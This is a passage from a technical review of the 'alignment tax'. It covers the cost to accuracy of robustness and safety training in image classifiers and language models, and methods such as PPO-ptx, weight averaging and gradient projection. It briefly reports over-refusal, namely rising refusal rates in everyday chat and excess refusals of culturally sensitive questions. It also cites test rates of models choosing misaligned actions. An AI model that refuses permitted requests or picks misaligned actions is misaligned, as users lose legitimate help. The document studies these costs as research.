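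Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain why adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary images even when every label is correct. When a smooth curve is fitted to a few points on a staircase, a straight line captures the overall slope and does quite well. Adding correct points just beside the originals, which show that each step is flat, makes the curve bend to fit the flat parts and swing away from the staircase elsewhere. With enough points this problem disappears, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. The paper also proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off in a simplified case, noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data.

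With real images it removed part of it. These are their results for a single network design on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabeled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

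Both kinds of accuracy were higher than in the earlier robust models. Compared with the ordinary classifier in the first row, the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. But the unlabeled images also help ordinary training. Compared with the ordinary classifier that used them, in the second row, the remaining loss is 4.6 points, so the extra data made up for some of the loss without removing its cause.

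Whether robust training lowers ordinary accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. Training against rotated and shifted images raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### Where robust training raised accuracy

Two studies found outright gains, though neither shows that a robust classifier is more accurate at its original job.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and reused them for twelve other classification tasks. When they froze each network and trained only a new final layer, the robust networks averaged about 5 points better than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs, the robust networks scored 81.16% against 60.08%.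 When they retrained the whole network, the average lead shrank to less than a point. With one network design, strong robust training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.08% to 97.27%. Robust training may therefore help a developer who only wants a starting point for another task, despite the large loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used attacked images to raise accuracy on ImageNet itself. Training on attacked images alone had lowered one medium-sized network's accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that the drop came from the layers that rescale a network's internal signals by the average and spread of each batch, since attacked and unaltered images have different statistics. Their method, AdvProp, gives attacked images their own set of these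 layers and discards it after training. It raised the accuracy of the large EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. Larger networks tended to gain more, as optimists about scale would expect. Those smaller than the mid-sized B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6.

However, Xie and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy and did not offer the result as a defense against attacks, so it can't count as a safety cost that reversed. The gain also required extra compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that AdvProp did much worse when trained with an ordinary amount of compute.

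### The gap that remains

As of April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, had 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both figures are well above those of the best of Raghunathan and colleagues' models. The runner-up looked more robust on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, with 75.28% accuracy, but attacks adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

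*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5%, almost 6 points above the RobustBench leader's 93.68%. Ordinary networks from the leader's own family score about 95% to 96%, which suggests a loss of only about 2 points, but they were trained without the leader's 300 million synthetic images. The gaps are larger on harder datasets. Among robust models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary model of the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (against a weaker attack) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

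Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others from the past five years and ranks them by the mean of ordinary and robust accuracy. The mean is a poor test of whether the trade-off has shrunk, because it also rises when a method loses one point of robust accuracy and gains two points of ordinary accuracy.

The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, number of images and image quality. By using computing more efficiently, they made a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder about one percentage point more robust with the same training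 compute. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end chips, and hundreds of millions of times what the record model used. Much of the accuracy once lost to robustness can now be recovered with more data and computing, but on these estimates scale alone can't recover the rest.

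Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. These reviewers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had either blurred the object beyond recognition or produced a convincing picture of something else. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%, assuming people would recognize every image the model got right. Three people are a small sample, but the result complicates the escape from the theorem. The attack cannot turn any CIFAR-10 image into another image in the dataset that has a different class, but for roughly 7% of the test images it can produce a picture that people no longer recognize as the original class. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would still have to give these pictures their original labels.

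## Benchmark losses in language assistants: the effects of model size and training data

Extra images recovered part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost through robust training. Developers of language models could hope that size would help instead, since a larger model might have room to learn safe behavior without losing other abilities. Several experiments from 2021 to 2023 seemed to show this. The models they tested are far behind current ones, but people still cite the results to argue that safety training doesn't make large models less capable.

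### A prompt that hurt small models and helped large ones

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared seven language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They placed a 4,600-word prompt before each test instead of training the models for safety. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant turning down a dangerous request. The prompt still made the models' text less toxic, and when the input was toxic, larger models improved more than smaller ones.

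To check whether the prompt reduced capability, the researchers took versions of the models fine-tuned on Python code and tested them with and without it. They used two programming tests: HumanEval, in which the model writes a function from a description, and QuixBugs, which they reworked into the same form. The smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. The researchers suggest that the prompt confuses small models, which seems plausible, since it puts thousands of words of unrelated chat before the programming problem.

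The prompt did, however, lower scores slightly at every model size on Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. But the question format affected scores much more than the prompt did, so this remaining loss may have little to do with safety.

All seven models had the same pretraining data and saw the same prompt, so size is the obvious explanation for the programming result. The result is unusually clear evidence of the effect of size, but it applies only to prompting, which doesn't change the network. Askell and colleagues warned that "more intensive alignment interventions" might still reduce performance.

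### RLHF at different sizes

The following year, many of the same researchers tried a more intensive intervention, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models and compared pairs of answers. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained preference models (another name for reward models) on both kinds of comparison, then used them to train assistants of every size.

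They then averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the average for small models. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised zero-shot scores, where the model sees no worked examples, and left few-shot scores, where it sees a few, about the same. They answered the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities with "an almost-categorical no". Assistants trained on both kinds of comparison were also much less harmful than those trained only to be helpful.

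RLHF probably taught the large models to answer questions without examples (zero-shot) and added little knowledge, since a base model catches up with the assistant once it sees a few solved examples (few-shot). The programming results support this interpretation. RLHF on models already fine-tuned on code lowered the HumanEval scores of small models and raised those of large ones, although the human feedback contained almost no programming. But the gain was modest, and the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when researchers gave it a prompt with a couple of code examples.

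The experiment also favored large models. The assistants learned from comparisons between answers that Bai and colleagues had collected with 52-billion-parameter models. These answers were much like the largest assistant's own but beyond the ability of the smallest, which had 13 million parameters. Bai and colleagues mention this possible explanation in a footnote. The tests also listed the answer choices explicitly, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. This format shouldn't by itself create a gap between a base model and an assistant of the same size, but it makes improvements with size look more sudden than they are.

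As with GPT-4 and its base model, this comparison can't isolate the loss caused by harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues' preference models give a better idea of it. Those trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness scored much worse than chance on the other quality, so the two aims do conflict. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Preference models judge answers and don't write them, so these figures don't measure the loss in an assistant, but they are the most direct evidence from these early studies that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in larger models.

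### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI's results from the same year look quite different. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Any benchmark loss therefore came from training the model to do what users want rather than to refuse.

After ordinary RLHF, scores on several public tests fell below those of GPT-3, the base model. The table shows the change in points when each prompt included a few solved examples. SQuAD, DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

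| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.2 |
| QuAC | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +2.9 |

The largest model lost the most on all five tests, though it gained almost 10 points on RTE, a separate test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Taken alone, this table suggests that the alignment tax grows with model size.

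The last column shows what happened when Ouyang and colleagues changed the training data. They had used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and called the new version PPO-ptx. It adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average over prompts x and answers y of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining texts t of [ log π(t) ]

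Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the ratio of π(y|x) to π₀(y|x) grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for this drift. For example, if the language model has become twice as likely to give some answer, the penalty at the default β of 0.02 is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014.

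The last term, which is new, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, and γ sets the term's weight. When γ is zero, the formula describes the first three columns of the table. A γ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

Ouyang and colleagues tried penalizing drift more heavily in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but even with β at 100 times its default, scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the lost skills involve other kinds of text. The pretraining term gives the model practice on that text. It roughly doubled the time needed for reinforcement learning, but training the largest InstructGPT this way still took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

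The recovery was incomplete. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score was 27.5 before fine-tuning and 15.2 after PPO-ptx. Much of that gap may come from the format of the answers, because DROP compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply scores badly. With solved examples, which show the expected format, the gap was only 1.9 points.

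Mixing pretraining text into RLHF lowered truthfulness, so this remedy does not meet the standard that safety must not fall. The benchmark table does not show this loss, and labelers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the PPO ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, an automatic grader found fewer true answers from the PPO-ptx models at all three sizes and with all three prompts tested. With the plain question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% with PPO to 68.9% with PPO-ptx in the largest model, and from 52.4% to 28.5% in the smallest. GPT-3 scored 25.1% and 19.3% at those sizes, so the remedy removed most of the gain from RLHF in the smallest model but only a small part of it in the largest.

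It is hard to say why the large models lost so much in OpenAI's experiment and nothing in Anthropic's. The two teams mostly used different tests, and Anthropic didn't use translation or the three reading tests in the table. Both used HellaSwag, on which the largest InstructGPT lost 3.8 points without solved examples. It had already lost 2.8 of those points after the fine-tuning step that came before reinforcement learning, a step Anthropic's experiment didn't include. Even with 175 billion parameters, the model still lost skills when OpenAI trained it on a narrow set of prompts.

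### GPT-4's exam scores

A year later, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it.

The average hides sizable changes in both directions. Scores rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad. They fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics and from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing. Some of these changes are surely noise. The chemistry exam normally has 60 questions, so an 11.6-point gain would be seven questions. With exams this short, a real loss in one subject could easily go unnoticed.

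OpenAI left the written-answer questions out of the comparison because a base model is bad at following instructions, and including them would have made the assistant look better than it should. That makes this a fairer test than many, but it covers only one model. GPT-4 differed from InstructGPT in size, data and training method, so the near-zero loss can't be credited to any one of them. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't capture other kinds of damage. For example, the same post-training made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right.

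### A threshold at 3.5 billion parameters?

If size does remove the conflict, at what size does that happen? Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for the answer in the scores of 63 base models from 16 families, a family being a set of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes. For each step up in size, Amin divides the change in truthfulness by the change in reasoning:

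γ₁₂ = change in TruthfulQA score ÷ change in HellaSwag score

This γ₁₂ is unrelated to the γ in OpenAI's formula. If a larger model gains 10 points on HellaSwag and loses 2 on TruthfulQA, γ₁₂ is −2/10, or −0.2, meaning that reasoning improved while truthfulness got worse. A positive value means that both rose. Between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points and TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so γ₁₂ is zero.

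Amin reports that in most families the value is negative among small models and positive among large ones. In Pythia, the best-studied family, it changes sign at about 3.5 billion parameters. In other families, the change occurs at sizes from 0.12 billion (OPT) to 7 billion (Falcon). The value is never negative in Phi and Qwen3, two families trained on carefully selected data. Amin concludes that the alignment tax is a design choice and that better data can remove it even from small models.

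The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it sounds. For Pythia, the 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the sign may never change within the family. Amin also gives a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models, so the models above the supposed threshold can't have moved far in the other direction. TruthfulQA was designed so that larger models would do worse, because they have picked up more popular myths. A negative γ₁₂ may therefore reflect this test more than any general conflict between reasoning and honesty.

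The evidence for data curation comes largely from two generations of Qwen models. Amin gives a value of 0.025 for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion. These values seem to measure how similar the models' internal states are on reasoning and truthfulness prompts, not the ratio above. Amin also concedes that other parts of the training changed between the two generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

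More basically, none of this measures the losses caused by safety training. Base models haven't had any safety training, and a correlation between two scores can't show how one would change if a developer deliberately raised the other. If the idea is right, safety training should do less damage to a base model above its family's threshold. Testing that would mean giving the same training to models on both sides of the threshold, as Bai and colleagues did, but in several families.

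### Safety in the pretraining data

Besides selecting pretraining data for quality, developers can select it to make a model safer, and the measured losses from doing this have been small so far.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared five ways of using human preferences in pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, in which a reward model rates the training text and developers label it based on the rating. The language model still learns from bad text but also learns to tell it from good. Conditional training tended to match the capabilities of ordinary pretraining and gave much better behavior. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, leaving out the bad text worked better.

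*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material on biological threats from the pretraining data and found no drop in unrelated capabilities. But the safeguard consists of the model not knowing certain biology, and general tests don't measure the loss of knowledge that also has legitimate uses.

*Alignment Pretraining* did find a drop. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material. For some models, they made about 1% of the data synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. Before any post-training, the share of test scenarios in which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. These are the models' capability scores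 after identical post-training, in percent:

| When the model saw the documents | Average of seven tests | ARC Easy (science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 85 | 66 | 53 |
| Throughout pretraining | 45 | 74 | 55 | 51 |
| In the last tenth of training | 47 | 83 | 58 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 63 | 47 |

The researchers call this a minimal safety tax. An average loss of 2 to 4 points is modest next to such a large change in behavior, but the 11-point losses on ARC Easy and on PIQA are large. Adding the documents late avoided most of the ARC Easy loss and gave up little safety. After post-training, the model with the short extra stage chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the one trained on the documents throughout. On MMLU, though, the late versions lost 6 points, compared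 with 2 for the early one.

Each version is a single training run, because pretraining is too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much of the loss is chance. Part of it may also be unrelated to safety. The creators of the web text had tuned its composition on several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores. Training a model with the same amount of neutral synthetic text would help to separate the effect of the safety content from the effect of changing the mixture.

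### A gain from reinforcement learning

In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reported an alignment bonus in an experiment much better designed than the early ones. The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing. One got OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other fields, and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction.

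The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 points on average, and significantly worse on three. It also did better on capability tests. It scored 76.2% against the first model's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks. Its gains of 4.8 points on competition mathematics and 1.2 points on instruction following could have been due to chance.

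Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so this design avoids the main weakness of comparisons with base models. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant improvement on the alignment tests they checked. This is good evidence that the rewards for beneficial traits improved alignment. But they report capability results only for the first two models, so the science and programming gains could have come from those rewards or just from adding varied, difficult conversations to the training.

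Users did pay something. Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is a low rate but nearly double the old one.

### Separating size from data

Most of the research can't establish whether model size or training data reduced the losses. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most studies relating safety to size compare only two to five sizes or mix models from different families. It also notes that many stop at 70 billion parameters and that the studies differ in how they define the level of safety.

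Studies of many current models tend to find that training matters more than size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, whose developers had used the same post-training throughout each family. Overall scores on its tests rose almost linearly with size up to about 4 billion parameters, but a model's balance between safety and usefulness depended mainly on its post-training. A very small model may be unable to learn complicated safe behavior, and once a model is large enough to learn it, the developer's choices matter more.

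*The Alignment Veto* (2025) reached a similar view by measuring how much more often models refuse culturally sensitive questions than harmless ones. The gap averaged 11.5 percentage points and had almost no correlation with model size across 17 models (0.169). With so few models, even a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance, so this isn't strong evidence that size has no effect. The comparison within the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families is more informative, because the gap widened with each further stage of post-training.

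Model size alone convincingly explains two of the improvements. The long prompt's harm to programming performance disappeared in larger models that had the same pretraining data, and larger preference models were better able to reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. InstructGPT's losses, by contrast, were greatest in the largest model, and recovering most of them required a change in the training data, which somewhat reduced truthfulness. OpenAI's 2026 gain also came from a change in data and rewards, with the amount of computing held fixed.

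The bonus that Bai and colleagues found in their large assistants is the result people cite most readily for the benefits of size, but like the GPT-4 and Qwen comparisons, it mixes the effects of size and training data. The small models in that experiment were also trained on feedback about another model's answers. Researchers could separate the two effects with a fairly simple experiment, by collecting feedback on the answers of a small model and a large one, then training each model on each set. If the small model keeps its skills when it learns from feedback on its own answers, much of the apparent effect of size was due to data.

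## Forgetting and lost reasoning: what causes them and which training methods reduce them

Such an experiment would show how much it matters whose answers a model learns from. Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns something new, suggests it matters a lot.

A neural network uses the same weights (its parameters) to do arithmetic, follow instructions and determine whether to refuse a request. Each step of safety training calculates how the model's error on the safety examples depends on each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error, even if the change makes the model worse at arithmetic.

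The effect of one step on a general skill is roughly

change in general error ≈ −η × (g_general · g_safety)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and η is the step size. If the sum is positive, the step reduces both errors, so safety training also improves the general skill, but if it is negative, the skill gets worse. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues treat this interference as one important source of the alignment tax, along with others such as poorly chosen data and optimizer settings.

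### Do larger models forget less?

A larger model might have more room to keep its skills apart. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) tested this on image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million photographs. Each classifier learned five of the CIFAR-10 image classes and then the other five. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first group while learning the second, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent.

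Making networks larger clearly reduced forgetting only if they had been pretrained. Networks trained from scratch also forgot more than pretrained ones. Because pretrained networks start out more accurate, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training them on the first group early, so that both kinds were equally accurate on it. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Their internal representations of different classes also overlapped less as the networks grew, much as Young's geometric account would predict. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) likewise found that a network's width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

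Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained BLOOMZ language models of four sizes on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from a model's original score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, forgetting rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest. These are the scores before the first task and after the last:

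| Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

Guessing earns about 25% on both tests. On the academic knowledge test, the smallest model started only about two points above that, and every model ended up close to it. On the reading test, the smallest model lost 81% of its points above 25%, while the largest lost 66%. By this measure, the largest model forgot the least. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the result. They also lacked the computing power to test models above 7.1 billion parameters, although BLOOMZ has a 176-billion-parameter version.

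A model's earlier training may also affect how much it forgets. LLaMA-7B's average on reasoning tests fell from 58.7% to 40.4% over the five tasks. Alpaca, a version of the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 60.1% to 53.7%. But BLOOMZ, also a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, forgot more than that model did.

None of this involved safety training. In the closest test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 for safety. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. MMLU scores fell by 0.6, 2.2 and 1.5 points. The drops show no trend with size, but three small models are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

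### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method makes a clearer difference. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) taught copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Some copies learned through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source. Others learned through online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They then tested all the copies on six sets of skills the model had before this training.

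The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills. Copies that learned the new task equally well through fine-tuning lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs, so an unlucky choice of settings probably doesn't explain the gap.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and the two methods lead the model to different ones. Suppose a model answers a question in style A 60% of the time, in style B 30% and in style C 10%, and only B and C are correct. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. It suppresses A and leaves B and C in their original proportions, at 75% and 25%. Fine-tuning on a textbook written entirely in style C pushes the model toward 100% C. Both methods produce correct answers, but fine-tuning on the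 textbook moves the model further from its original behavior.

The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = sum over answers y of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the new model's. The divergence is 0.92 for the mixture of B and C and 2.30 for the textbook. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends up at the fully correct solution with the smallest divergence.

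The divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. To study this closely, the researchers trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%. (These figures swap p and q in the formula. The original order did almost as well in the small network, at 93%.)

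However, the answers a model learns to give seem to affect forgetting more than the algorithm used to train it. In the digit experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself.

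Nobody has yet explained why a large divergence on one task should damage unrelated skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test models as large as those leading companies sell. Refusal may also be a harder case than chemistry, because if a model almost never refuses harmful requests, there will be few refusals for reinforcement learning to reward.

### The cost returns in reasoning models

By 2023, alignment training seemed to reduce the largest assistants' benchmark scores little or not at all. The loss reappeared in early 2025 in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, which other developers had made by training the same Qwen chat model on different reasoning data.

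Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful question is followed by the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. These are the results for s1.1-32B, the model they studied most closely. The reasoning score is the average across three mathematics and science tests, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

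| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain instead lowered its reasoning score by 7.1 points and eliminated only half of the harmful answers.

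The other two models also lost reasoning ability. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain worked worst on LIMO-32B, which lost 8 points on GPQA while its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point after SafeChain training, or two questions out of 198. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar text does less damage. That fits *RL's Razor* well, but the model also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

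The training was harsh because DirectRefusal teaches a model to think for only one sentence, and the training data included no harmless requests to show when longer thought is useful. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues say their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Still, the losses are far too large to be due to chance, and they occurred in models much larger than those in most studies of forgetting.

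### Averaging weights and limiting updates

Sun and colleagues compared four of the methods researchers have tried to reduce these losses, on two chat models fine-tuned on 10,000 safety examples. In the table, IFEval again measures how well a model follows instructions, and StrongReject measures how well it resists harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject | Llama3.1-8B: IFEval | Llama3.1-8B: StrongReject |
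|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 57.3 | 90.5 | 57.1 | 97.3 |
| With weight averaging | 61.7 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| With low-rank updates | 51.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 96.6 |
| With general examples mixed in | 53.4 | 70.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 |
| With gradient projection | 63.0 | 87.4 | 60.3 | 94.8 |

Weight averaging is the simplest. After training, the developer blends the old and new models, weight by weight:

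blended weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × trained weight

With α at 0.5, a weight that went from 0.8 to 1.2 ends up at 1.0. The method needs no old training data, and the developer can try several values of α without retraining the model.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off curve than nearly all the other methods they tried, which included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and low-rank updates. Mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

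Lin and colleagues found that blending only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores, rather than giving the compromise between the two models expected from a plain average. They suggest that these layers handle basic features that every task needs, such as the meanings of words, so two models that have learned somewhat different features can complement each other. They therefore developed a version with a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly available chat model, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4, used as a judge, also picked the blended model's answers slightly more often than the original's.

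However, these experiments scored answers with a reward model or GPT-4, and neither score is a direct test of safety. In the table above, averaging recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following in both models but lowered resistance to harmful requests by 20 to 24 points. It mostly moved those models back along the trade-off curve toward their untrained versions. A different α might have given a better balance.

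Low-rank updates limit how training can change the network. The developer freezes each large grid of weights and trains a small correction to it, formed by multiplying two narrow grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the table, low-rank updates lowered IFEval by about 6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, despite adjusting far fewer numbers. When Sun and colleagues added a second stage of training on preferences, Llama's IFEval score dropped to 16.8 with low-rank updates, compared with 43.3 with ordinary updates. A small correction can evidently change a model's behavior a great deal, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight changes is a poor guide to forgetting.

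### Removing the part of each update that does harm

Gradient projection acts on the interference itself. Before each safety update, it removes the part that would change performance on a set of general examples. Take a network with only two weights, and suppose the gradients are

g_general = (0.6, 0.8) and g_safety = (1, −2)

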